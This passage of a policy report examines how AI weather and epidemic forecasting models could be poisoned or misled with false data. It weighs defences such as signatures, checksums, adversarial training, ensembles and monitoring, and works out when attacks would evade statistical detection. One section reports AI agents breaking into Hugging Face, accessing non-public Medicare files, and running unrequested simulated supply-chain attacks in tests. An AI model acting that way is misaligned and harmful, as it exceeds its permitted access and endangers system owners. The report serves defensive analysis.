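| A line fault changes it to 13.4 °C | detects the change | detects the change | no help |
| Someone changes both the reading and its checksum on the way | misses it | detects the change | helps only if it logs every step |
| The weather service corrects it to 18.1 °C | no longer matches | no longer matches | shows who corrected it and why |
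| Someone steals the station's private key and sends false readings | misses it | misses it | may conflict with the station's own log |
| Someone heats the thermometer | misses it | misses it | misses it |

The last row gives the most important limit. A signature shows who sent a value and that nobody changed it afterwards, but it cannot show that nobody interfered with the thermometer. In the Paris case, a valid signature could still have helped investigators by pointing them to the station, or to someone with its key, rather than to the computers that handled the reading later.

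Signatures also become harder to use as data move along the chain. When the weather service converts the report to another format, the station's signature does not match the new file, so the service has to keep the original or sign the new version. Data assimilation then combines the reading with millions of others. If ECMWF signed the resulting analysis, the signature would show that ECMWF had produced it, but not that all the observations used in it were genuine.

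### The international exchange of observations

National weather services exchange observations through an information system coordinated by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency. The second version, WIS 2.0, became operational on 1 January 2025, and WMO aims to complete up to 90% of the transition by 2030, according to its *WIS2 Overview*. WMO explains that the older Global Telecommunication System relies on private links, whereas WIS 2.0 uses the public Internet. This makes data easier to share, but services can no longer rely on a closed network to keep out outsiders.

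Each national centre runs a computer called a node, which sends out a short notice with a download link whenever a new file is ready. Other computers, called Global Brokers, pass the notice on, and Global Caches copy the file and offer it to users.

WMO sets binding rules for the system in a manual and gives practical advice in a guide (WMO, 2025). It defines the notices in a draft standard (WMO, 2024), the main part of which is also in the manual.

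| Measure | Status in WIS 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Description of each dataset, including where it originated | mandatory |
| Approval of each new node by the country's representative to WMO | mandatory |
| Checksum in each notice | recommended |
| Name of the provider that first processed the data, when another centre distributes them | recommended |
| Encrypted connections | preferred; unencrypted links allowed |
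| Digital signature | not among the fields defined for a notice |

Some centres use checksums. NWP SAF, a European group that supplies software for using satellite data in forecasting, has a script that calculates a SHA-512 checksum for each satellite file and puts it in the notice.

A Global Cache should reject a file that does not match the checksum in its notice. Because the checksum is optional, a notice may not include one. The cache should then accept the file as valid, and it may add its own checksum before passing the notice on. That checksum shows only that the file has not changed since it reached the cache, but a forecasting centre could easily mistake it for one from the original source.

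Encryption, similarly, protects a notice only as it travels between computers, not inside the computers that pass it on. A signature from the national centre could protect the data for the whole journey. It would have to cover the file rather than the notice, because each cache changes the notice's identifier and link.

The mandatory descriptions also contain little information about individual readings, because one description covers a whole dataset, which can hold five days of observations from every station in a country. The catalogue does check that each description comes from the centre named in it, which makes it harder to publish data under another centre's name.

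The manual requires WMO's evaluation of new centres to establish whether their data "fully satisfy the requirements for security, authenticity, and reliability". But the checks WMO lists for a new node cover only its topic names, the format of its notices, and whether its servers work, not whether the data are authentic. The guide's chapter on security refers readers to older guidance.

The draft standard for notices contains the sentence "No security considerations have been made for this standard." WMO explains that its core data are open to everyone. Open data don't need to be kept secret, but they still need protection against alteration. In a draft standard for monitoring messages that WMO published in April 2026, the security section still began with "TODO".

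WMO's training is stricter than its rules. The workshop slides *WIS2 Node implementation* (2025) include advice to encrypt connections, give outsiders read-only access and use a firewall. The rules may change. According to WMO's *Meeting of the Expert Team on WIS2 Implementation and Transition* (2026), experts planned to review the WIS documents in June 2026 before submitting them to a commission session in November.

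Aviation weather reports have a similar gap. In an undated online discussion, *How are Signatures/Provenance/Integrity handled?*, a participant says that WMO's aviation format does not yet use signatures. Closed aviation networks give some assurance to users who connect directly, but perhaps not to those who receive the data secondhand. The Common Alerting Protocol, a format for emergency warnings, does provide for signatures, so an agency can sign a storm warning even if nobody signed the observations behind it.

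### Records of weather stations

Under separate rules, WMO members must record each station's position, surroundings and instruments in a shared database called OSCAR/Surface. Some entries are mandatory, while others are optional or depend on the type of station.

These records are most useful for explaining legitimate changes. If a station's temperatures rise by 0.3 °C in May and the record shows that a new thermometer was installed that month, nobody needs to suspect tampering. But WMO relies on each country to keep its entries up to date, and someone who tampers with an instrument will not record it. A camera or a log of who opened the station's housing would help an agency more against tampering.

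### Weather balloons and satellites

Weather balloons carry small instrument packages called radiosondes, which send their measurements to the ground by radio. More than 800 sites around the world launch over 400,000 radiosondes a year, according to *Radiosonde message authentication*, a 2025 paper by the radiosonde manufacturer Vaisala. The messages have traditionally included checksums to detect transmission errors but no protection against forgery. In 2023 the security researcher Paz Hameiri demonstrated that a ground station could accept falsified messages.

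Vaisala recommends adding a message authentication code. This works much like a signature, except that the sender and receiver share a single secret key. Before each launch, the ground station generates a random key and passes it to the radiosonde. During the flight, the radiosonde calculates a code from each message and the key. The ground station repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. The full code is 32 bytes long, but it can be as short as 8 bytes. The chance of guessing an 8-byte code is

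$$\frac{1}{2^{64}} \approx 5 \times 10^{-20}$$

A digital signature would take up 64 bytes, but anyone with the public key could check it. With a shared key, only the ground station can check the code, so a forecasting centre has to trust the station. However, radiosondes fall back to the ground, where anyone can pick one up and perhaps extract the key. If a station used the same private key for a month or a year, the finder could still forge messages with it, whereas a key that works for only one flight would be useless by then. Vaisala has an interest in new security features because it sells radiosondes, but the weakness of ordinary checksums is not in dispute. It is unclear how many radiosondes in use today authenticate their messages.

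Satellite operators have to protect the commands they send up, the measurements that come down and the ground stations that handle both. Space Policy Directive-5, the 2020 US directive on space cybersecurity, calls for authentication or encryption of command and telemetry links, but it sets out principles rather than detailed rules for each satellite. The EU's NIS2 directive makes security measures mandatory for many operators of ground facilities that support space-based services. It is hard to tell from public documents which weather satellites authenticate their measurements.

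In 2014 the US Commerce Department's inspector general reported almost 24,000 instances of high-risk vulnerabilities in the ground system for NOAA's new polar-orbiting satellites. That figure is too old to describe the system today. In 2011 a commission that advises the US Congress reported that someone had interfered with NASA's Terra satellite for several minutes in 2008, completing every step needed to command it but issuing no commands. Terra is a research satellite, but weather centres have used wind estimates from its images.

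Many weather satellites also broadcast their measurements openly, so that local stations can use them within minutes. Signing the broadcasts would let users check the source of the data. Unlike encryption, it would not stop people without a key from reading the data.

ECMWF divides its network into security zones and uses several layers of defence, according to Mahendran and colleagues. They conclude that securing the sources of data, mostly through procedural measures, is the best protection against attacks on AI weather models, because attackers may evade monitoring and because training a model to resist attacks could make its forecasts worse.

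### Keeping track of archive versions

An archive that agencies use to train models also has to show which version of the data a developer received. ECMWF uses names such as ERA5T and ERA5.1 to distinguish its official versions, but a developer cannot tell from the name whether a particular copy is intact.

Checksums could do this for a whole archive if each one depended on the one before:

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1},\, d_t)$$

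Here d_t is the file for month t, H is a cryptographic hash, and h_t is the new checksum. If someone changed the file for June 1987, the checksums for that month and every later month would change. Two institutions could compare their entire archives by comparing their last checksums, as long as they trusted each other to calculate them honestly. For an official correction, ECMWF would add a new entry and keep the old one so users could see both.

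Showing that data is unaltered is harder with ERA5 than with a fixed set of files. The Climate Data Store prepares each download for the dates, region and quantities that a user selects. A checksum can show that a file arrived intact, but a user who selects a larger region will get a different checksum even if both files are genuine.

WMO recommends giving data and software version numbers and keeping old documentation available. It also advises centres not to mix experimental and operational model runs in one dataset, so that users can tell them apart. WIS 2.0 cannot replace an archive because its Global Caches only have to keep a file for 24 hours.

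Developers need the same kind of record for their models. If an agency records which files it used to train each version, it can tell which models to retrain when someone finds false data. Otherwise, it may have to treat every model from the period as suspect.

### Health reports

American law protects patients' records better than it protects the counts that epidemic forecasters use. The security rule of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires hospitals to guard electronic records against improper alteration and log activity in the systems that hold them. Hospitals have had some choice about how to confirm that a record is unaltered, but in January 2025 the US health department proposed making nearly all such measures mandatory. The rule generally does not cover weekly admission totals, because they do not identify patients.

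Individual health records can carry information about their source. FHIR, a common format for exchanging health data, has a type of entry that records who created or changed something and can include a digital signature. US certification rules require record systems to handle the name of the organisation that wrote an entry and the time it did so. But this information is lost when a hospital reports only its total number of patients.

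Suppose a state health department sends the CDC the counts for 100 hospitals and signs the file. The signature shows what the state sent, but not whether the hospitals reported the same numbers to the state or counted their patients correctly. To check both, each hospital would have to sign its own count, and someone would have to compare a sample of the counts with patient records.

The Delphi group keeps earlier versions of many surveillance series, so researchers can see which count was available on a given day. The COVID-19 forecast hub uses GitHub, which is built on Git, a version control system that links each change to earlier ones through checksums. An administrator can still rewrite the history, but it would then differ from copies that other people had already downloaded.

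The International Health Regulations require countries to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of potential health emergencies. WHO can also ask the country concerned to verify reports from other sources, and the country must give a first reply within 24 hours. WHO can therefore question official figures, but a country can meet the deadline without providing any proof that its data are unaltered.

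### The skill needed to break in

Mahendran and colleagues assume that attacks on AI weather models would require substantial expertise and sustained effort, but recent evidence suggests that AI can now supply some of both. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the site where ECMWF shares AIFS. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described the break-in that August. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off completed a simulated supply-chain attack that nobody had requested in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An OpenAI agent also gained access to non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance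 scheme. That access does not show that an agent could change a surveillance count unnoticed, and the publicly released version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. An attacker would also still have to design false observations that survived data assimilation and changed the forecast as intended. Even so, agencies should no longer rely on a shortage of skilled intruders to protect their archives.

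### Official guidance

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers data used to train and operate AI systems, so it applies to an archive such as ERA5 as well as to each day's observations. The agencies recommend tracking where data came from, checking them with cryptographic hashes, and signing each trusted revision. They also suggest a signed provenance database in which entries can be added but not deleted.

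This guidance is voluntary. A weather service could follow much of it within its own systems, but it has less control over observations from other countries, because it cannot sign a reading for the station that took it.

The US standards agency, NIST, published a taxonomy of attacks on AI in 2025. It classifies them by the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, and by whether they happen during training or use. It therefore separates poisoning that makes a model worse in general from poisoning that affects chosen cases or plants a backdoor. The taxonomy can help an agency decide which defences to test, but it is not a security standard that a model can pass. Mahendran and colleagues note that NIST also points to a lack of benchmarks for poisoning and evasion, which leaves agencies dependent on teams that try to break their systems.

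### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act applies only to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. It requires their providers to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Mahendran and colleagues omit "where appropriate" when they quote the article, which makes the duty look stricter than it is.

Ordinary weather forecasting is not subject to Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act because it is not on the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. Some argue instead that the Act does not regulate weather forecasting in particular because issuing warnings is a matter for sovereign states. Their conclusion is largely right, but the Act's text does not support their reason. Article 2 excludes military, defence and national security uses, and systems developed solely for scientific research, but not weather services or public warnings.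 The Act's definitions of providers and deployers also include public authorities.

A weather model could still come under the article as part of a larger system. Annex III includes safety components in the management of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. If a company built an AI weather model into a system that protects a power grid from storms, that system might be high-risk. A public forecast would probably not become high-risk just because a grid operator read it.

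Health forecasting has no general exemption either. The high-risk list includes AI systems that sort emergency patients by urgency or set priorities for dispatching ambulances. AI in a medical device is also high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment before sale. But EU guidance on medical software excludes programs that do not serve individual patients, such as those for epidemiological studies. A national epidemic forecast would therefore normally fall outside both groups, and generally would not need the protection against poisoning that high-risk systems must have.

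The EU has postponed even the high-risk duties, to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act also encourages voluntary codes of conduct for other AI systems. Mahendran and colleagues recommend one for weather forecasting that covers cybersecurity and human oversight, and they are preparing guidelines that could serve as a template. Such a code could commit weather services to publishing checksums and signing their observations, neither of which WIS 2.0 requires. But European forecasts depend on many observations from countries that might never adopt the code.

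## Making the models harder to mislead

A weather service cannot make other countries digitally sign their observations, and a signature would not reveal that someone had heated the thermometer. Some false data will therefore reach the models. Trimmed fitting can remove some false records from a training set, but it does not protect a trained model from false input.

### Training on altered inputs

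In adversarial training, developers attack a model while they train it. At each step they search for the small change to the input that does the most damage, then adjust the model so that it gives the right answer despite the change:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \operatorname{average}_{(x,\,y)} \Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y the correct output, and L the error of the model f with parameters θ. The inner part searches for the worst change δ no larger than ε, and the outer part is ordinary training.

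Adversarial training partly works for images. In 2017 Madry and colleagues used it on a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. Accuracy on attacked photographs rose from 3.5% to about 46%, but accuracy on unaltered ones fell from 95% to 87%. Each training step included seven steps of attack, so training took roughly eight times as much computing. Imgrund and colleagues expect adversarial training to require too much computing for the leading weather models, or to make them less accurate compared with physics-based ones.

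Another difficulty is that the method assumes the right answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. That is true of a stop sign with a sticker on it, but not always of weather. Suppose a storm comes ashore if the wind steering it exceeds 5 m/s and otherwise stays at sea. The archive contains one day when the wind was 5.02 m/s and the storm came ashore, and another when it was 4.98 m/s and the storm stayed at sea. Training with changes of up to 0.1 m/s would teach the model to expect both outcomes at every wind speed between 4.92 and 5.08 m/s. Its forecasts in that range would be uncertain, even for the two days whose outcomes are in the archive.

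Mahendran and colleagues therefore advise against using the method in its usual form. They would add altered inputs only where a small change greatly alters the forecast when it should not. The attack on GenCast that made rain vanish without increasing it nearby may have exploited such a weakness, but developers would have to confirm this with a test in a physics-based model. The white paper also suggests training on states close to the boundary between an extreme event and an ordinary one. This could help the model tell the two apart, but it would take a lot of computing and might make other forecasts worse.

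No weather model yet comes with a mathematical guarantee against small changes, as Imgrund and colleagues point out. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described for image classifiers in 2019, shows why one is hard to get. The user runs the model many times with random noise added to the input and takes the majority answer, such as "storm" or "no storm". If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the runs agree, no change smaller than

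$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can reverse the majority. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all input values. If 99.9% of the runs agree, R is 3.09σ. The attack on GenCast changed about 5 million values by 0.071 standard deviations of the background error each, which gives a total size of 0.071 × √5,000,000, or 159. To guarantee the answer against that attack, the added noise would have to be about 51 times the usual background error, which would leave little of the real weather in the input. Even with only 50,000 independent values, it would have to be five times that error.

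### Comparing with a physics-based forecast

An agency could check a learned model's warnings against a physics-based forecast. Imgrund and colleagues consider this inadequate for two reasons. If the agency runs the physics-based model only when the learned model predicts extreme weather, an attack that hides a storm triggers no check. And a disagreement between the models doesn't prove an attack, since learned models sometimes predict extreme events earlier and more accurately.

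The first objection does not apply to ECMWF or NOAA, which run both kinds of model every day. A storm missing from the learned forecast would still appear in the physics-based one, unless the false data misled both models. This check costs little for now because the agencies already need the physics-based model to produce the analysis. It would become expensive if models that forecast directly from observations made the analysis unnecessary.

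The second objection is stronger. Suppose the two models disagree seriously about a region on one day in 20 for ordinary reasons, and someone attacks on one day in 10,000. Even if every attack caused a disagreement, only about one disagreement in 500 would come from an attack.

Forecasters can issue a sensible warning without proving an attack. Suppose a town should protect itself when the risk of a flood is above 10%. If the learned model gives 2% and the physics-based one 40%, the average is 21% and the town acts. It stays unprotected only if forecasters give the learned model more than 79% of the weight, which they might well do after learned models' successes with storms such as Hurricane Isaias.

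Forecasters have good reason not to rely too heavily on the learned model in the worst weather. An April 2026 study in *Science Advances* found that AI models underperform on record-breaking events because they tend to predict weather like that of the past, according to Mother Jones' *Trump cuts to weather data may make forecasts less reliable, experts warn* (2026). Physics-based models do not have this problem. The finding is compatible with the good results that Imgrund and colleagues mention, because most extreme events break no records. The weakness also gives an attacker some cover, since forecasters could blame it if an attack made the learned model miss a record storm.

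Agencies can also make an attack easier to notice by displaying the learned and physics-based forecasts separately. NOAA's hybrid ensemble has 31 members of each kind. If an attack removed a storm from all the learned members while 25 of the physics-based members still showed it, the combined probability would be 40%. A forecaster who saw only that figure might take it for ordinary uncertainty, but the disagreement would be hard to overlook if the display gave separate counts of 0 of 31 and 25 of 31.

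### Using several different models

Mahendran and colleagues suggest that combining models could make it impossible for an attacker to find a change to the data that misleads all of them and still looks like natural noise. Forecasters could also treat a larger spread among the forecasts as a reason to be less confident.

How much this helps depends on how similar the models' weaknesses are. Suppose n models are equally sensitive to small changes, and c measures how far their sensitivities overlap, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). If the effects of small changes simply add up, a change that misleads all n models has to be larger than one that misleads a single model by a factor of

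$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,c}}$$

The attack on GenCast needed changes of about 4.0% of the background error to produce a false forecast of extreme wind, and its noise limit allowed 7.1%. The table shows the formula's result for that figure.

| Number of models | Change needed with no overlap | Change needed with an overlap of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 6.9% | 4.9% |
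| 4 | 8.0% | 5.1% |

With four entirely unrelated models, the change required for the attack would exceed its limit. With an overlap of 0.5, the required change would stay within the limit however many models were used, because it never exceeds 5.7%. Real models do not respond this simply, and nobody has measured the overlap between agencies' models. It is probably well above zero, though, because attacks designed for GenCast also reduced the rain in GraphCast's forecasts in two of three cases. If an agency takes the median of its models' forecasts, as epidemic hubs do, the attacker has to mislead only just over half of the models.

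All 51 members of AIFS ENS come from one trained network, so they do not count as different models. ECMWF also lost some variety when it stopped running models developed elsewhere, such as Aurora. Variety in design gives little protection against training-data poisoning if all the models were trained on ERA5.

### Monitoring the input data

Agencies can also watch for changes in the statistics of their data. Mahendran and colleagues mention the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two sets of values. For every possible threshold, the test finds the share of each set that lies below it, and the result is the largest gap between the two shares. When an agency compares n independent values with a usual pattern that is well known, chance alone produces a gap above 1.63/√n about 1% of the time.

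The test would miss the attack on GenCast by a wide margin if it were applied to the finished analysis. With one temperature at each of 65,160 grid points, the limit is 0.0064. Temperatures near the ground vary by roughly 20 °C across the globe, so changes of 0.07 °C would produce a gap of only about 0.0000015.

Testing each satellite separately could work much better, because an attacker using a single satellite has to falsify its readings by more than the resulting change in the analysis. Suppose the readings have a typical error three times that of the background, so that each gets a weight of 10%. To move the analysis by 7.1% of the background error, the readings must be off by 71% of that error. This widens the usual spread of differences between the readings and the background by 2.5% and opens a gap of about 0.006. With 500,000 independent readings a day, the gap exceeds the test's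 limit of 0.0023 and raises an alarm. If errors at neighbouring points are so closely related that the readings are worth only 50,000 independent ones, the limit rises to 0.0073 and the attack goes undetected. The test would also miss an operator who had falsified the data since launch, because there would be no normal pattern to compare with.

Innocent changes would also cause alarms. When ECMWF improved its physics-based system in 2026, the analyses shifted enough to make the older AIFS noticeably worse. Imgrund and colleagues add that extreme weather is unusual by definition, so a detector of unusual data may raise alarms most often when a real storm is coming. Mahendran and colleagues still recommend monitoring, because even monitoring that some attacks can evade limits what an attacker can do. Their recommendations include checking whether data are physically plausible by comparing the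 whole globe with earlier states and single stations with their surroundings.

### Relying only on trusted sources

Imgrund and colleagues propose using only observations from trusted, carefully validated sources for military and space operations. They accept that forecasts might become less accurate and that someone could still compromise a trusted source. Outside weather research, Probasco (2026) also describes corrupting data to mislead an opponent in *The Data Is the Target*, as a military strategy that the growth of AI analysis has made possible, with consequences for civilian users of data.

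A public weather service would lose a great deal by following the same rule. A European centre that trusted only European operators would keep 14 of the 66 satellites that Imgrund and colleagues count under American, European and Chinese agencies. It would lose much less by leaving out only the three Chinese satellites, but that would not protect it against a break-in at an American or European ground station.

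Fewer observations also make the remaining ones harder to check. With fewer balloon launches, for example, errors in satellite data are harder to detect. Staffing cuts have forced the US National Weather Service to scale back its launches, according to reports that Mother Jones cites. A spokesperson for the service replied that it still collects a wealth of data from satellites, balloons, buoys and land-based sensors.

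A less drastic option would be to keep all the data and test how much a forecast depends on each source. Weather centres already rerun past forecasts without one type of instrument to measure how useful it is. Before a major warning, a centre could prepare a second analysis without one operator's satellites. If a hurricane disappeared from the forecast only when that operator's data were included, forecasters would have reason to suspect those data. This would not prove that the data had been poisoned, because the satellites might have detected something that no other instrument did. Each extra analysis takes far more computing than a learned forecast, so a centre could do this only for a few groups of satellites and a few important storms.

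### Red teams and human forecasters

In computer security, a red team tries to break into a system so that its owner can fix the weaknesses before an attacker finds them. For a weather service, the most useful red-team exercise would be to feed false observations into a separate copy of the whole system, including quality control and data assimilation. This would show how much of a false signal survives those two stages, which the published attacks on AI weather models skipped.

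A red team's failure to mislead the system is only limited reassurance. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3% (with 95% confidence). That figure applies only to attacks like the ones tested, and a real attacker would look for a different kind.

Human forecasters should catch the crudest attacks. Arif and colleagues expect a meteorologist would easily notice their unrestricted attack on FourCastNet, because the altered variables would develop inconsistently with one another.

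However, forecasters may find it hard to use implausible physics as a sign of tampering. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, a study led by Hisu Kim and Jin-Ho Yoon, compared a year of GenCast's forecasts with ECMWF's physics-based ones and examined whether the usual accuracy scores would reveal a physically unsound forecast. As its title suggests, a learned model can score well and still get some of the physics wrong. Forecasters who are used to such flaws have less reason to take one as a sign of an attack.

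Programs that show which inputs most influenced a forecast could help. If a predicted storm depended almost entirely on data from a single satellite pass, a forecaster could check that pass first. But Mahendran and colleagues warn that an attacker can change a forecast while keeping its explanation the same, or change the explanation while keeping the forecast. An attacker can also use explanations to find where a model is most sensitive. Producing them for a large weather model may also take too much computing power for everyday use.

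### Publishing or withholding a model's parameters

Imgrund and colleagues think that keeping a model's parameters secret would greatly hinder attacks like theirs. Secrecy would not stop someone from heating a thermometer or poisoning an archive.

Withholding parameters now would also come late, because those of GraphCast, GenCast and AIFS are already public. An attack designed on one of these models might also work on a private version fine-tuned from it. An agency might get some of the protection of withholding parameters by publishing a model but keeping its latest fine-tuned version private, although outsiders could not check that version.

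Openness also has security benefits. Researchers found the weaknesses in GenCast, GraphCast and FourCastNet because they could download the models. A weather service that uses another agency's model can test it for tampering if it has the parameters. Mahendran and colleagues acknowledge that published details can help attackers, but do not consider this a serious problem in itself because most attacks would still require a break-in to change the data.

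Poorer countries would probably lose most from secrecy. A physics-based global model needs a supercomputer and a large team of specialists. The latest learned models can produce a forecast in under ten minutes on a single computer that even a poorly funded national service can afford. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers forecasts of the monsoon's arrival that drew on two openly available models, Google's NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AIFS. If agencies released only finished forecasts, local services could use them but could not adapt the model or keep running it if the supplier stopped.

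An agency can also publish information about a model without releasing its parameters. ECMWF says that teams in the AI Weather Quest, a competition to forecast weather several weeks ahead, provide summaries of their training data and computing systems. Such summaries could show which models were trained on a corrupted archive, and would help an attacker much less than the parameters would.

The case for withholding model parameters looks weak while agencies still run physics-based models alongside the learned ones. It would be stronger if a single learned model produced the forecasts directly from observations, because an attacker who had the parameters could then compute exactly which readings to change.

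### Whether to delay deployment

Imgrund and colleagues argue that agencies should delay large-scale use of AI weather models unless they can fully trust the sources of their data. Mahendran and colleagues largely take wider adoption for granted and, instead of a delay, recommend several layers of protection, including secure data sources, monitoring, red teams, outside audits and a voluntary code of conduct.

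The two groups agree on much of the technical evidence. Both think that some attacks could escape monitoring and that adversarial training has serious drawbacks. They differ in how much weight they give to an attack that nobody has yet carried out. Imgrund and colleagues are thinking of attacks by governments, some of which operate their own weather satellites and would not need to break in. Mahendran and colleagues also mention that possibility but stress the effort an attack would take and consider the worst case very unlikely.

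Taken literally, the condition for ending the delay could never be met, because no agency can fully trust about 100 satellites under several governments. Delay also postpones better forecasts that could save lives. Shrader and colleagues estimated that halving the errors in temperature forecasts would save more than 2,000 American lives a year. No AI model is known to have halved those errors, but even a much smaller improvement would be worth having.

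The proposal is also out of date. ECMWF's first AI model was already operational when the paper appeared in October 2025, and NOAA's followed two months later. Both agencies kept their physics-based models, which removes much of the danger described by Imgrund and colleagues, who were writing about systems "on the verge of replacing traditional meteorological methods". Their argument is much more convincing against retiring physics-based models than against running AI models beside them.

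Imgrund and colleagues say they have begun a disclosure process with GenCast's developers and hope to work with them on countermeasures. Neither Google nor ECMWF appears to have replied publicly, and NOAA's view is unclear. The closest thing to a response is the white paper, which ECMWF published with a disclaimer. It treats the attack as a serious threat but describes the attack's ability to escape monitoring as "claimed".

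It is also unclear whether any of these agencies requires a new model to pass a test against deliberate attacks before using it. Imgrund and colleagues recommend that developers routinely test models against attacks like theirs. An agency could measure the smallest change that produces a false storm, as a share of the background error, and reject any new version that was easier to mislead than the current one. This would not make the model safe, but it would show whether models were becoming less secure as they became more accurate.
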